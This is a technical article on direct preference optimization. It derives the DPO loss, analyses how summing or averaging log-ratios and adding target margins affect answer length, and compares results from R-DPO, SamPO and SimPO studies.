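# Length normalization and target margins in direct preference optimization

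## How a preference loss turns log-probabilities into rewards

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example holds a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Methods that use neither a separate scoring model nor reinforcement learning are called direct alignment methods.

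Two changes recur among the many variants of DPO that followed. Length normalization divides an answer's score by its number of tokens. A target margin requires the better answer to score higher than the worse one by a set amount. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) combined the two in a method called Simple Preference Optimization, and the resulting models did well on a benchmark that adjusts for answer length. It remains unclear whether the changes correct a real bias in DPO or mainly suit benchmarks of that kind. Most of the early experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used models of roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters, which newer models have since surpassed.

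### Tokens, answers and pairs

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, depending on the prompt $x$ and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

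In this formula, $\pi$ is the model and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an extra token can lower the sum but cannot raise it. Ten tokens, each with probability one half, give a log-probability of about −6.9, and twenty such tokens give about −13.9. The average per token is about −0.69 in both cases.

The model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$. Most direct alignment methods also keep a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "winning" and "losing"). In classical RLHF, people compare two of the model's answers. Automatic labels are a common substitute. In some of their experiments, Meng and colleagues drew five answers to each prompt from the starting model,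 scored them with a small ranking model, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

A pair records which answer won and nothing about by how much. To learn from it, one has to assume something about how quality turns into preference. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

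$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88% of the time.

Fitting rewards to a set of pairs by maximum likelihood means minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, averaged over the pairs, where $\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ is the reward gap. The loss is 0.69 when the gap is zero, 0.13 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the loss, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

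### From a penalized objective to DPO

RLHF trains the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

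Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem. For a given prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$, the partition function, is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on the second term, and the first is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, because a KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when the two distributions coincide. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The formula is of little direct use, however, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write.

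The way around this is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Let $h_*(y)$ stand for the log-ratio in this formula, $\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two such rewards. The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

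$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\big(h_*(y_w) - h_*(y_l)\big) + \underbrace{\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log Z(x)}_{=\,0}$$

Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ and inserting the gap into the Bradley-Terry loss yields DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

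DPO scores an answer with an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, computed directly from the models' log-probabilities. Like the log-probabilities, this reward is a sum over tokens.

The derivation produces a sum and does not justify replacing it with an average. Dividing each reward by the length of its answer gives the two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms different denominators, so they no longer cancel unless the answers are equally long. Length normalization therefore needs a separate argument or experimental support. DPO's own guarantee applies only to the ideal optimum and assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences correctly. It does not guarantee that a policy trained on a finite set of pairs will write answers of a sensible length.

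### How hard each pair pushes

Training moves the policy against the gradient of the loss. For DPO the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket on the right gives the direction of the update, toward a higher probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is 0.88 at a gap of −2, where the policy ranks the pair the wrong way, 0.5 at zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4, so pairs that are already ranked correctly by a wide gap hardly move the policy. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the method could make the model's output degenerate.

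The weight shrinks but never reaches zero, so when the same answer always wins in a pair, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) attribute a form of overfitting to this and propose Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which steers the gap toward a finite value.

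A target margin $\gamma$ changes the weight to $\sigma(\gamma - \Delta)$. With $\gamma = 1$, a pair whose gap is 2 has a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.12, so training keeps widening the gap for longer. The direction of that pair's update stays the same. Length normalization changes both the weight and the direction, because it changes the gap inside the weight and divides each answer's gradient by that answer's length.

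The constant $\beta$ scales the gap inside the weight and also multiplies the whole gradient, so changing it changes the size of the training step too. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) separates these two effects with a rescaled loss. One of its comparisons is between standard DPO at $\beta = 0.01$ and the rescaled loss with a learning rate 100 times smaller, which the theory predicts should behave alike.

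### One loss with slots for the changes

DPO and its relatives fit into a single formula:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[f\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - m\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \frac{\beta}{n(y)}\Big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - c\,\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big)$$

The score $s$ is the implicit reward. Setting $n(y) = 1$ keeps the sum over tokens, and $n(y) = |y|$ turns it into an average. Setting $c = 1$ keeps the reference model, and $c = 0$ drops it. The term $m$ is the margin. The function $f$ is $-\log \sigma$ for every method below except IPO, where $f$ squares its argument.

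| Method | Sum or average | Reference model | Margin $m$ | Function $f$ | Usual $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | sum | yes | 0 | $-\log\sigma$ | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | average | yes | 0 | $-\log\sigma$ | about 5 |
| SimPO | average | no | constant $\gamma > 0$ | $-\log\sigma$ | 2 to 2.5 |
| R-DPO | sum | yes | $\alpha(\lvert y_l\rvert - \lvert y_w\rvert)$ | $-\log\sigma$ | 0.01 to 0.1 |
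| IPO | sum | yes | $1/(2\tau)$ | square | fixed at 1; $\tau$ varies |

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) similarly breaks more than ten methods into seven components, including length normalization, the margin and the choice of reference. It lists IPO as having no margin, but the constant $1/(2\tau)$ in IPO's loss is a target that the gap should match and not exceed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) also writes DPO and IPO as one function of the reward gap and sets IPO's target to 1, which is equivalent when $\beta = 2\tau$.

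*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) introduces R-DPO, whose margin varies with the pair. The margin is negative when the chosen response is longer, so such pairs change the policy less. The sign is easy to get backwards. Subtracting a length penalty directly from DPO's implicit reward, as a formula in *RainbowPO* does, would make those pairs change the policy more.

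Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and divides each log-ratio by the answer's length. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, uses this variant and credits it to Meng and colleagues. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, calls the ordinary DPO objective "inherently length-normalized", although the formula of Rafailov and colleagues sums over tokens without dividing by length. The study trains its own models with the explicitly normalized version, using $\beta = 5$ for seven of the eight.

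Values of $\beta$ from different rows of the table are not directly comparable. The DPO, R-DPO and SimPO figures are the ranges that Meng and colleagues searched, and in a later run they set SimPO's $\beta$ as high as 10. The ranges differ mostly because SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them. With $\beta = 2$, averaging over a 200-token answer multiplies its summed log-probability by 2/200, or 0.01, an ordinary DPO value. For a 20-token answer the multiplier is 0.1, so length normalization acts like a $\beta$ that shrinks as answers get longer.

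The slots also interact. Meng and colleagues point out that regrouping DPO's terms puts the reference model's gap between the two answers, $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, where a margin would be. Viewed this way, DPO already has a margin that differs from pair to pair. SimPO replaces it with one constant, so an experiment that compares DPO with SimPO changes the averaging, the reference model and the margin all at once.

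### Two questions about the slots

Summing and averaging log-ratios can favor different answers. Suppose training has raised the probability of every token by 1% over the reference model in a 200-token answer, and by 2% in a 50-token answer. The summed log-ratios are about 2 and 1, so DPO's implicit reward favors the long answer. The averages are about 0.01 and 0.02, so length-normalized DPO favors the short one. Many small gains can outweigh a few larger ones in a sum, which suggests one way a policy could drift toward longer answers. Experiments are needed to show whether real policies drift this way and whether averaging stops them, since both depend on the data.

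The other question is how to tell whether a method has corrected a bias or only fits a benchmark better. Length bias, a tendency to favor longer answers whatever their quality, can occur in the preference data, the training loss or the judge that grades the finished model. Much of the evidence comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline's. The raw win rate is the share of these comparisons that the model wins. The length-controlled win rate is a statistical estimate of what that share would be if both models' answers were equally long.

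Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the effect of adjusting for length by telling the baseline model to be either concise or as detailed as possible and comparing the results with its ordinary answers. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Some of the remaining spread may reflect real differences in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful, but the length-controlled rate clearly still depends on how a model has been told to write.

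If length normalization or a margin corrects a bias that DPO learns from its data, the benefit should be largest where chosen responses are longer than rejected ones and should shrink where the lengths match. It should also appear on measures that don't adjust for length, such as accuracy in mathematics or the votes of human users, and should remain when $\beta$ is tuned separately for each method. A gain in the length-controlled win rate alone is weaker evidence, because a model can achieve it by writing shorter answers that the judge rates no higher than before. However, if the judge favors long answers, a model that maintains its raw win rate while writing less may well have improved.

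## The long answers of DPO and an explicit length penalty

Park and colleagues published the first study devoted to answer length in DPO in 2024. They trained models on two sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), and TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries. In both sets, people had favored longer answers only slightly. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens in HH and rejected ones 75.7; in TL;DR the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet the models trained with DPO wrote answers that were, on average, about twice as long as those in the data.

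### From a four-token difference to double the length

Park and colleagues first fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model that is small by current standards, on example answers for one epoch (one pass over the data). They then ran DPO with $\beta$ at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts from each resulting policy. Answers got longer as $\beta$ got smaller, which gave the policy more freedom to move away from the reference model. Many were far longer than the answers people had compared in the preference data.

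In a run on HH with $\beta = 0.1$, answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge, peaked at the same point. Over the rest of the two epochs, answers got longer and the model moved further from the reference model, but the win rate did not improve. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO learned length first, which raised the win rate because GPT-4 favors long answers, and never learned the harder features of the data. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but one run with one judge cannot rule out ordinary overfitting.

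### How a sum lets length in

DPO sums the log-ratios of an answer's tokens, so small gains accumulate. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 nats (units of the natural logarithm) over the reference model. A 400-token answer then gains 4 nats and a 100-token answer gains 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, their rewards are 0.4 and 0.1, even though the gain per token is the same.

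Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, attribute DPO's long answers to the loss itself. They argue that DPO overestimates the reward gap when the chosen response is longer, underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter, and therefore learns more from the first kind of pair. The last step is doubtful, because an inflated gap $\Delta$ lowers the pair's weight in the gradient, $\sigma(-\Delta)$. However, the number of tokens whose probabilities the update pushes does grow with length.

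Decreases in log-probability also accumulate over tokens. If training lowers every token's log-probability by 0.01 nats, the long answer loses 4 nats and the short one loses 1. A long chosen response therefore loses more than a short rejected one, and DPO gives the pair a larger weight. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) may have observed this effect. It plotted DPO's loss on 1,000 random pairs against their difference in length and concluded that training prioritizes pairs whose chosen response is longer.

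Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) make a different argument in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities and find that each derivative is inversely proportional to the corresponding probability. Because long answers have very small probabilities, they infer that DPO pushes hardest on long chosen responses. But training changes the model's parameters, and the gradient of a probability with respect to those parameters is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The probability therefore cancels, leaving DPO's usual gradient, which weights the chosen and rejected responses equally.

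Park and colleagues measured the correlation between DPO's implicit reward and answer length. They found little or none on the answers in the dataset, but on the policy's own answers, length explained 30 to 46% of the variance in reward. They conclude that DPO, like classical RLHF, goes wrong on answers unlike those in its training data. However, some of the correlation would appear whatever the preference labels were. When a policy samples its own tokens, the expected log-ratio at each step is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the sum tends to rise with length. This does not hold for answers from a dataset. DPO also does not train on the policy's own answers, so their high rewards cannot by themselves explain why the policy began to write longer answers.

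### A length penalty that turns into a margin

The remedy that Park and colleagues propose, R-DPO, starts one step before the loss. They subtract a charge of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The solution has the same form as before, with $r - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r$:

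$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \alpha|y|}{\beta}\Big)$$

Solving for the reward moves the length term to the other side, where its sign flips:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $r$ is the reward behind the labels, including any fondness for length, and the log-ratio has to account only for what remains after the charge. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels as in DPO. With $\Delta$ for DPO's own reward gap, the loss becomes

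$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\Delta + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

This is DPO with a margin of $\alpha(|y_l| - |y_w|)$.

With $\alpha = 0.01$, a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100, the length term adds 2 to the logit, the number inside $\sigma$. If the policy's own gap is zero, this lowers the weight on the pair from 0.50 to 0.12, because length already accounts for most of the label. If the lengths are swapped, the term is −2 and the weight rises to 0.88. Park and colleagues liken this to a separate learning rate for each example.

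In this solution, each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$, before $Z(x)$ rescales the whole distribution. With $\alpha = 0.01$, that factor is 0.98 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.82 at $\beta = 0.05$, so the same $\alpha$ has the strongest effect at small $\beta$, where DPO had lengthened its answers most.

R-DPO kept answers much closer to the starting model's length. GPT-4 compared each policy's 256 answers with the chosen responses in the dataset. At a given $\beta$, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on HH and slightly lowered it on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. Penalized policies with small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of plain DPO at $\beta = 0.5$, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. These differences are well beyond sampling noise, since 256 comparisons give a 90% interval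 of roughly 5 points either side of a 50% win rate.

The matched comparison is between a policy that $\beta = 0.5$ kept near its starting point and one that moved much further from it. It shows that the penalty lets training go further without the usual growth in length, but not that R-DPO beats DPO at the same $\beta$. Still, GPT-4 tended to favor long answers, so holding the win rate steady with much shorter ones counts in R-DPO's favor.

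Park and colleagues report conflicting settings, so anyone repeating the work has to choose among them. For TL;DR, they give $\alpha$ as 0.05 in the comparison of lengths, as 0.2 and 0.5 in the text on win rates, and as 0.02 and 0.05 in an appendix. The small values are more plausible because the lengths of TL;DR summaries have a standard deviation of about 14 tokens, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ a difference of only 10 tokens would shift the logit by 5, outweighing everything else in the pair. For HH, the main values are 0.005 and 0.01, but they list 0.1 for the two-epoch run and 0.05 for the printed sample answers. They also give $\beta$ as 0.01 for the matched-length result, but that value is not among those tested and is probably a slip for 0.1.

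A small extra experiment used Phi-2, a 2.7B model from Microsoft, and UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written answers ranked by GPT models. The penalty cut the average length from 276 to 269 tokens and barely changed the score on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions (6.50 against 6.48). Plain DPO had lengthened the answers by only 24 tokens, so the penalty had little added length to remove.

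### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

Lu and colleagues change which log-ratios the loss sums, without adding a penalty to the reward. Their method, SamPO, randomly draws as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one has, and sums only their log-ratios. In the example above, it would draw 100 tokens from the 400-token answer, and both answers would gain 1. Liu and colleagues keep every token but give less weight to those beyond the shorter answer's length, and report answers 10 to 40% shorter than DPO's. SimPO also removes the accumulation, by averaging.

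The expected sum of log-ratios over $n$ randomly drawn tokens is $n$ times the answer's average log-ratio. SamPO's expected reward gap is therefore $\beta$ times the shorter answer's length times the difference between the two answers' average log-ratios. SamPO is thus length-normalized DPO with a $\beta$ that varies by pair, plus sampling noise.

To isolate the effect of length, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2 13B, an open model from 2023, on each subset and averaged its scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. Before this training, the model averaged 49.7. DPO raised the average to 51.0 on the long subset but lowered it to 40.6 on the short one, where the instruction-following score fell from 37 to 6.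 With SamPO, the model averaged 50.8 on the long subset and 49.7 on the short one.

This is good evidence that summing can do harm when lengths differ, since the measure does not reward long answers. It also counts against the claim that DPO disregards pairs with short chosen responses, because a policy that disregarded them would have stayed near 49.7. The collapse may have occurred because DPO can easily widen the gap by lowering the probability of each of the many tokens in a long rejected response.

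The ablations on the full dataset are less clear. Lu and colleagues also tried an averaged version, which multiplies the difference between the average log-ratios by the mean length of the two answers. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.5%, against 15.0% for DPO and 17.6% for SamPO. They say that averaging erases the variation among tokens. But the averaged and sampled gaps have the same expectation apart from the multiplier, so if the difference in win rate is not due to chance, it must come from the scale of the gap or the noise. Three random seeds of an iterated SamPO on Llama 3 8B gave 34.0 to 35.1%, which suggests that chance alone would seldom produce a difference of 3 points.

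Lowering $\beta$ shortened answers in SamPO, the opposite of its effect in DPO. Llama 3 8B wrote 421 tokens per answer before training. After one epoch of SamPO, it wrote 424 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 317 at $\beta = 0.01$. The length-controlled win rate was 26.7% at the higher setting and 33.1% at the lower one, while the raw win rate fell from 26.7% to 24.8%, so much of the apparent gain depends on the adjustment for length.

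Human graders provide a check that does not depend on the adjustment. Lu and colleagues trained a 72B model on about 480,000 preference samples and had 30 annotators mark its answers as acceptable or wrong. The average share of acceptable answers was 70.0% before preference training, 72.0% with DPO and 78.2% with SamPO. SamPO's largest gain over DPO was in logical reasoning. Lu and colleagues do not report the lengths of these answers.

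### Labels, judges and the loss

The labels, the judge and the loss, the three possible sources of length bias, each call for a different remedy.

A judge biased toward length inflates the scores of long answers when the trained model is evaluated. This should be corrected in the evaluation, either with a length-controlled win rate or with baseline answers of similar length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) used the second method on the Tulu 2 models. DPO's gain in win rate shrank from 4.7 to 3.2 points for the 7B model and from 6.5 to 5.1 for the 13B model, so most of the gain remained. Newer judges may need less correction. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with filler in one test and cut them short in another, to distinguish a preference for length from a preference for completeness. All five judges could recognize the more complete answer, and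 a Claude model slightly disfavored the padded ones.

When a model labels the training data, its preferences bias that data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO on labels from GPT-4o with DPO on labels from a simple rule based on model size, and found that the GPT-4o labels led to answers about 200 characters longer. Raheja and Pochhi attribute DPO's verbosity to chosen responses that are systematically longer than the rejected ones.

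R-DPO addresses length bias in the labels by attributing part of each preference to length, but the right penalty depends on the data. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested it on MultiPref, a set of 30,847 human judgments. Where one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, the longer one won 73% of the time. Plain DPO added 96 tokens to the answers of a 0.5B model and 68 to those of an 8B model. R-DPO with $\alpha = 0.005$ removed 77% and 89% of that increase, respectively, but shifted the implicit reward toward shorter answers. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the 0.5B model's answers fell to 138 tokens, less than half their length before DPO. A penalty that is mild for 40-token summaries can outweigh the other differences between answers of several hundred tokens. In iterated training, however, *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025)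 found that R-DPO shortened answers only a little. A penalty can also push training toward other flaws, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show for overconfidence in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

Ferrara and colleagues propose learning the labelers' bias during training, by adding a learned constant to the logit when the chosen response is markedly longer and subtracting it when the rejected response is. This removed about half of DPO's extra length at both scales. In the 0.5B model, the implicit reward then predicted human choices about equally well whether or not the lengths differed, but the model's answers were still roughly 50 tokens longer than before DPO. Those extra tokens might be detail that people wanted, bias that a single constant cannot capture, or an effect of the summed loss.

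SamPO and averaging address the loss. *Limite 1B* (2026), a recent technical report on a small model, divides DPO's log-ratios by length because the summed gap grows with the number of tokens, and states that this removes the bias. If accumulation were the main reason for long answers, SamPO ought to shorten them wherever DPO had lengthened them. The record is mixed:

| Data and model | Tested by | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO |
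|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Tulu 2 13B | Lu and colleagues | 262 | 372 | 250 | 339 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B | Lu and colleagues | 421 | 422 | 377 | 375 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | Lu and colleagues | not given | 54 | 47 | 70 |
| MultiPref, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Ferrara and colleagues | 289 | 385 | 311 | 421 |
| MultiPref, Llama 3.1 8B | Ferrara and colleagues | 310 | 378 | 317 | 383 |

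The figures are average answer lengths in tokens, with $\alpha = 0.01$ for R-DPO in the first three rows and 0.005 in the last two. Lu and colleagues call R-DPO "length-normed DPO", although it does not divide by length. The table omits their HH results because they capped those answers at 256 tokens and DPO's averaged 250, so most must have reached the cap.

R-DPO gave shorter answers than DPO in every row. SamPO gave longer ones in two, and on MultiPref with the 8B model the difference was within the noise. SamPO's answers may be longer because summing fewer tokens gives smaller gaps, which keep the weights high and let the policy move further from the reference model. In the 0.5B model, SamPO did move further than DPO, with a KL divergence of 0.044 per token against 0.033. The second row is hard to explain by the loss alone, since DPO left the length of Llama 3 8B's answers unchanged on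 the same dataset where it lengthened Tulu 2's by 42%.

Ferrara and colleagues also report that MultiPref's labelers favored Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, yet in the 0.5B model DPO amplified only length by more than the variation between seeds. The loss seems to explain this difference, because it sums over tokens, and length adds terms to that sum while formatting need not. But 58.7% of the judgments involved a marked difference in length and only 26.4% a difference in formatting, so DPO also had more than twice as many chances to learn about length as about formatting.

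DPO can also shorten answers if the preference labels favor shorter ones. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the chosen answers followed a short template, and outputs fell to 15 words under plain DPO and 2 under SamPO. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, trained a 0.6B model to write short Chinese essays, with labels from a judge that chose the shorter text in 68% of pairs. The prompts asked for about 300 characters, but the median output fell from 237 characters to 75 under plain DPO.

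Qian then kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters, which left very little length difference for the summed loss to accumulate. The median length still fell to 121. Qian attributes this to the judge, which preferred a colloquial style, and colloquial texts tend to be brief. The experiment is small, with only 90 pairs, but it shows that neither matching lengths in the data nor removing accumulation from the loss guarantees a stable length. Across these studies, the labels largely determine whether answers get longer or shorter. The summed loss can magnify the change, as the collapse on UltraFeedback's short subset suggests, but the evidence through 2026 does not establish it as a separate cause of long answers.

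## SimPO's average log-probability and the test of removing it

SimPO drops DPO's reference model and divides an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The loss subtracts the target margin $\gamma$ from the gap between two such rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

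Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's division by response length and trained again, and the resulting models were much worse. Later methods often treat averaging as essential. *InSPO* (2025), for example, calls it "crucial for preventing the model from exploiting length differences". The experiment supports averaging in SimPO, but it is much weaker evidence about DPO, because SimPO without the division sums raw log-probabilities, whereas DPO sums log-ratios.

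### How averaging changes the gradient

With $\Delta$ for SimPO's reward gap, the gradient of its loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(\gamma - \Delta)\Big(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big)\Big]$$

As in DPO, the weight in front is largest for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. Unlike DPO, SimPO also divides by length inside the bracket, so each token enters the update with a factor of 1/200 in a 200-token answer and 1/100 in a 100-token answer. In DPO every token has a factor of 1, so a longer answer adds more terms. Meng and colleagues infer that long answers can dominate DPO's training. However, the terms can partly cancel, so an answer twice as long doesn't necessarily move the policy twice as far.

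### One pair, summed and averaged

Take a pair in which the chosen response is twice as long as the rejected one and also more probable per token:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 100 | |
| Average log-probability (nats) | −1.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Summed log-probability (nats) | −200 | −120 | −80 |

The chosen response has a higher average log-probability than the rejected one but a lower sum. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1.6$, the values that Meng and colleagues used for one of their Mistral models, SimPO's reward gap is 0.4 and the pair's weight is $\sigma(1.2)$, or 0.77. The policy ranks the pair correctly, but the gap is smaller than the margin, so training keeps widening it.

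A summed reward ranks the same pair wrongly, scoring the rejected response 80 nats higher than the chosen one. If the rejected response's log-probability stayed fixed, the chosen response's average would have to rise from −1.0 to above −0.6 to correct the ranking, which means raising the typical token probability from 0.37 to above 0.55. Meng and colleagues argue that this forces the policy to inflate the probabilities of long sequences and makes degenerate output more likely.

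If the labels are reversed so that the shorter, 100-token answer is the chosen one, the sum already favors it by 80 nats, and the pair hardly affects the policy. At $\beta = 0.1$ and without a margin, the weight is 0.9997 when the long answer is chosen and 0.0003 when the short answer is. Summing raw log-probabilities therefore makes the policy learn mostly from pairs whose chosen response is longer, even if the dataset contains just as many pairs whose chosen response is shorter. A smaller $\beta$ weakens this effect. At $\beta = 0.01$, the two weights are 0.69 and 0.31.

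A sum of log-probabilities favors short answers when used as a score, so *InSPO* presents averaging as a way to avoid an incentive toward shorter text. But the same sum can teach a policy to write longer text when it is used as a training loss. This difference may explain why people describe the length bias in opposite ways.

### Removing the division

Meng and colleagues ran the ablation (a test that removes one component) in two settings, keeping the margin and the rest of the training procedure. Mistral-Base starts from a 7B model they had fine-tuned on conversations, and uses the UltraFeedback pairs. Mistral-Instruct starts from a publicly released chat model and uses pairs of that model's own answers. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions whose win rate is not adjusted for length.

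| Setting | Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Length, AlpacaEval 2 | Length, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | average | 21.5% | 20.8% | 16.6% | 1,868 | 699 |
| Mistral-Base | sum | 11.9% | 13.2% | 9.4% | 2,345 | 851 |
| Mistral-Instruct | average | 32.1% | 34.8% | 21.0% | 2,193 | 539 |
| Mistral-Instruct | sum | 19.1% | 19.7% | 16.3% | 2,067 | 679 |

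The length-controlled win rate fell by 9.6 and 13.0 points. The raw and Arena-Hard win rates also fell, so the adjustment for length did not create these drops. The drops are also far larger than the standard deviation of the AlpacaEval results, a little over 1 point. Setting the margin to zero caused smaller drops. Even without the division, both models had higher length-controlled win rates than the models they started from, which scored 8.4% and 17.1%.

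Meng and colleagues report the lengths without units. The AlpacaEval figures are almost certainly in characters, because that benchmark's leaderboard measures length in characters and an average of 2,193 tokens would exceed the 2,048-token cap that Meng and colleagues set on training sequences. The Arena-Hard figures are probably in tokens.

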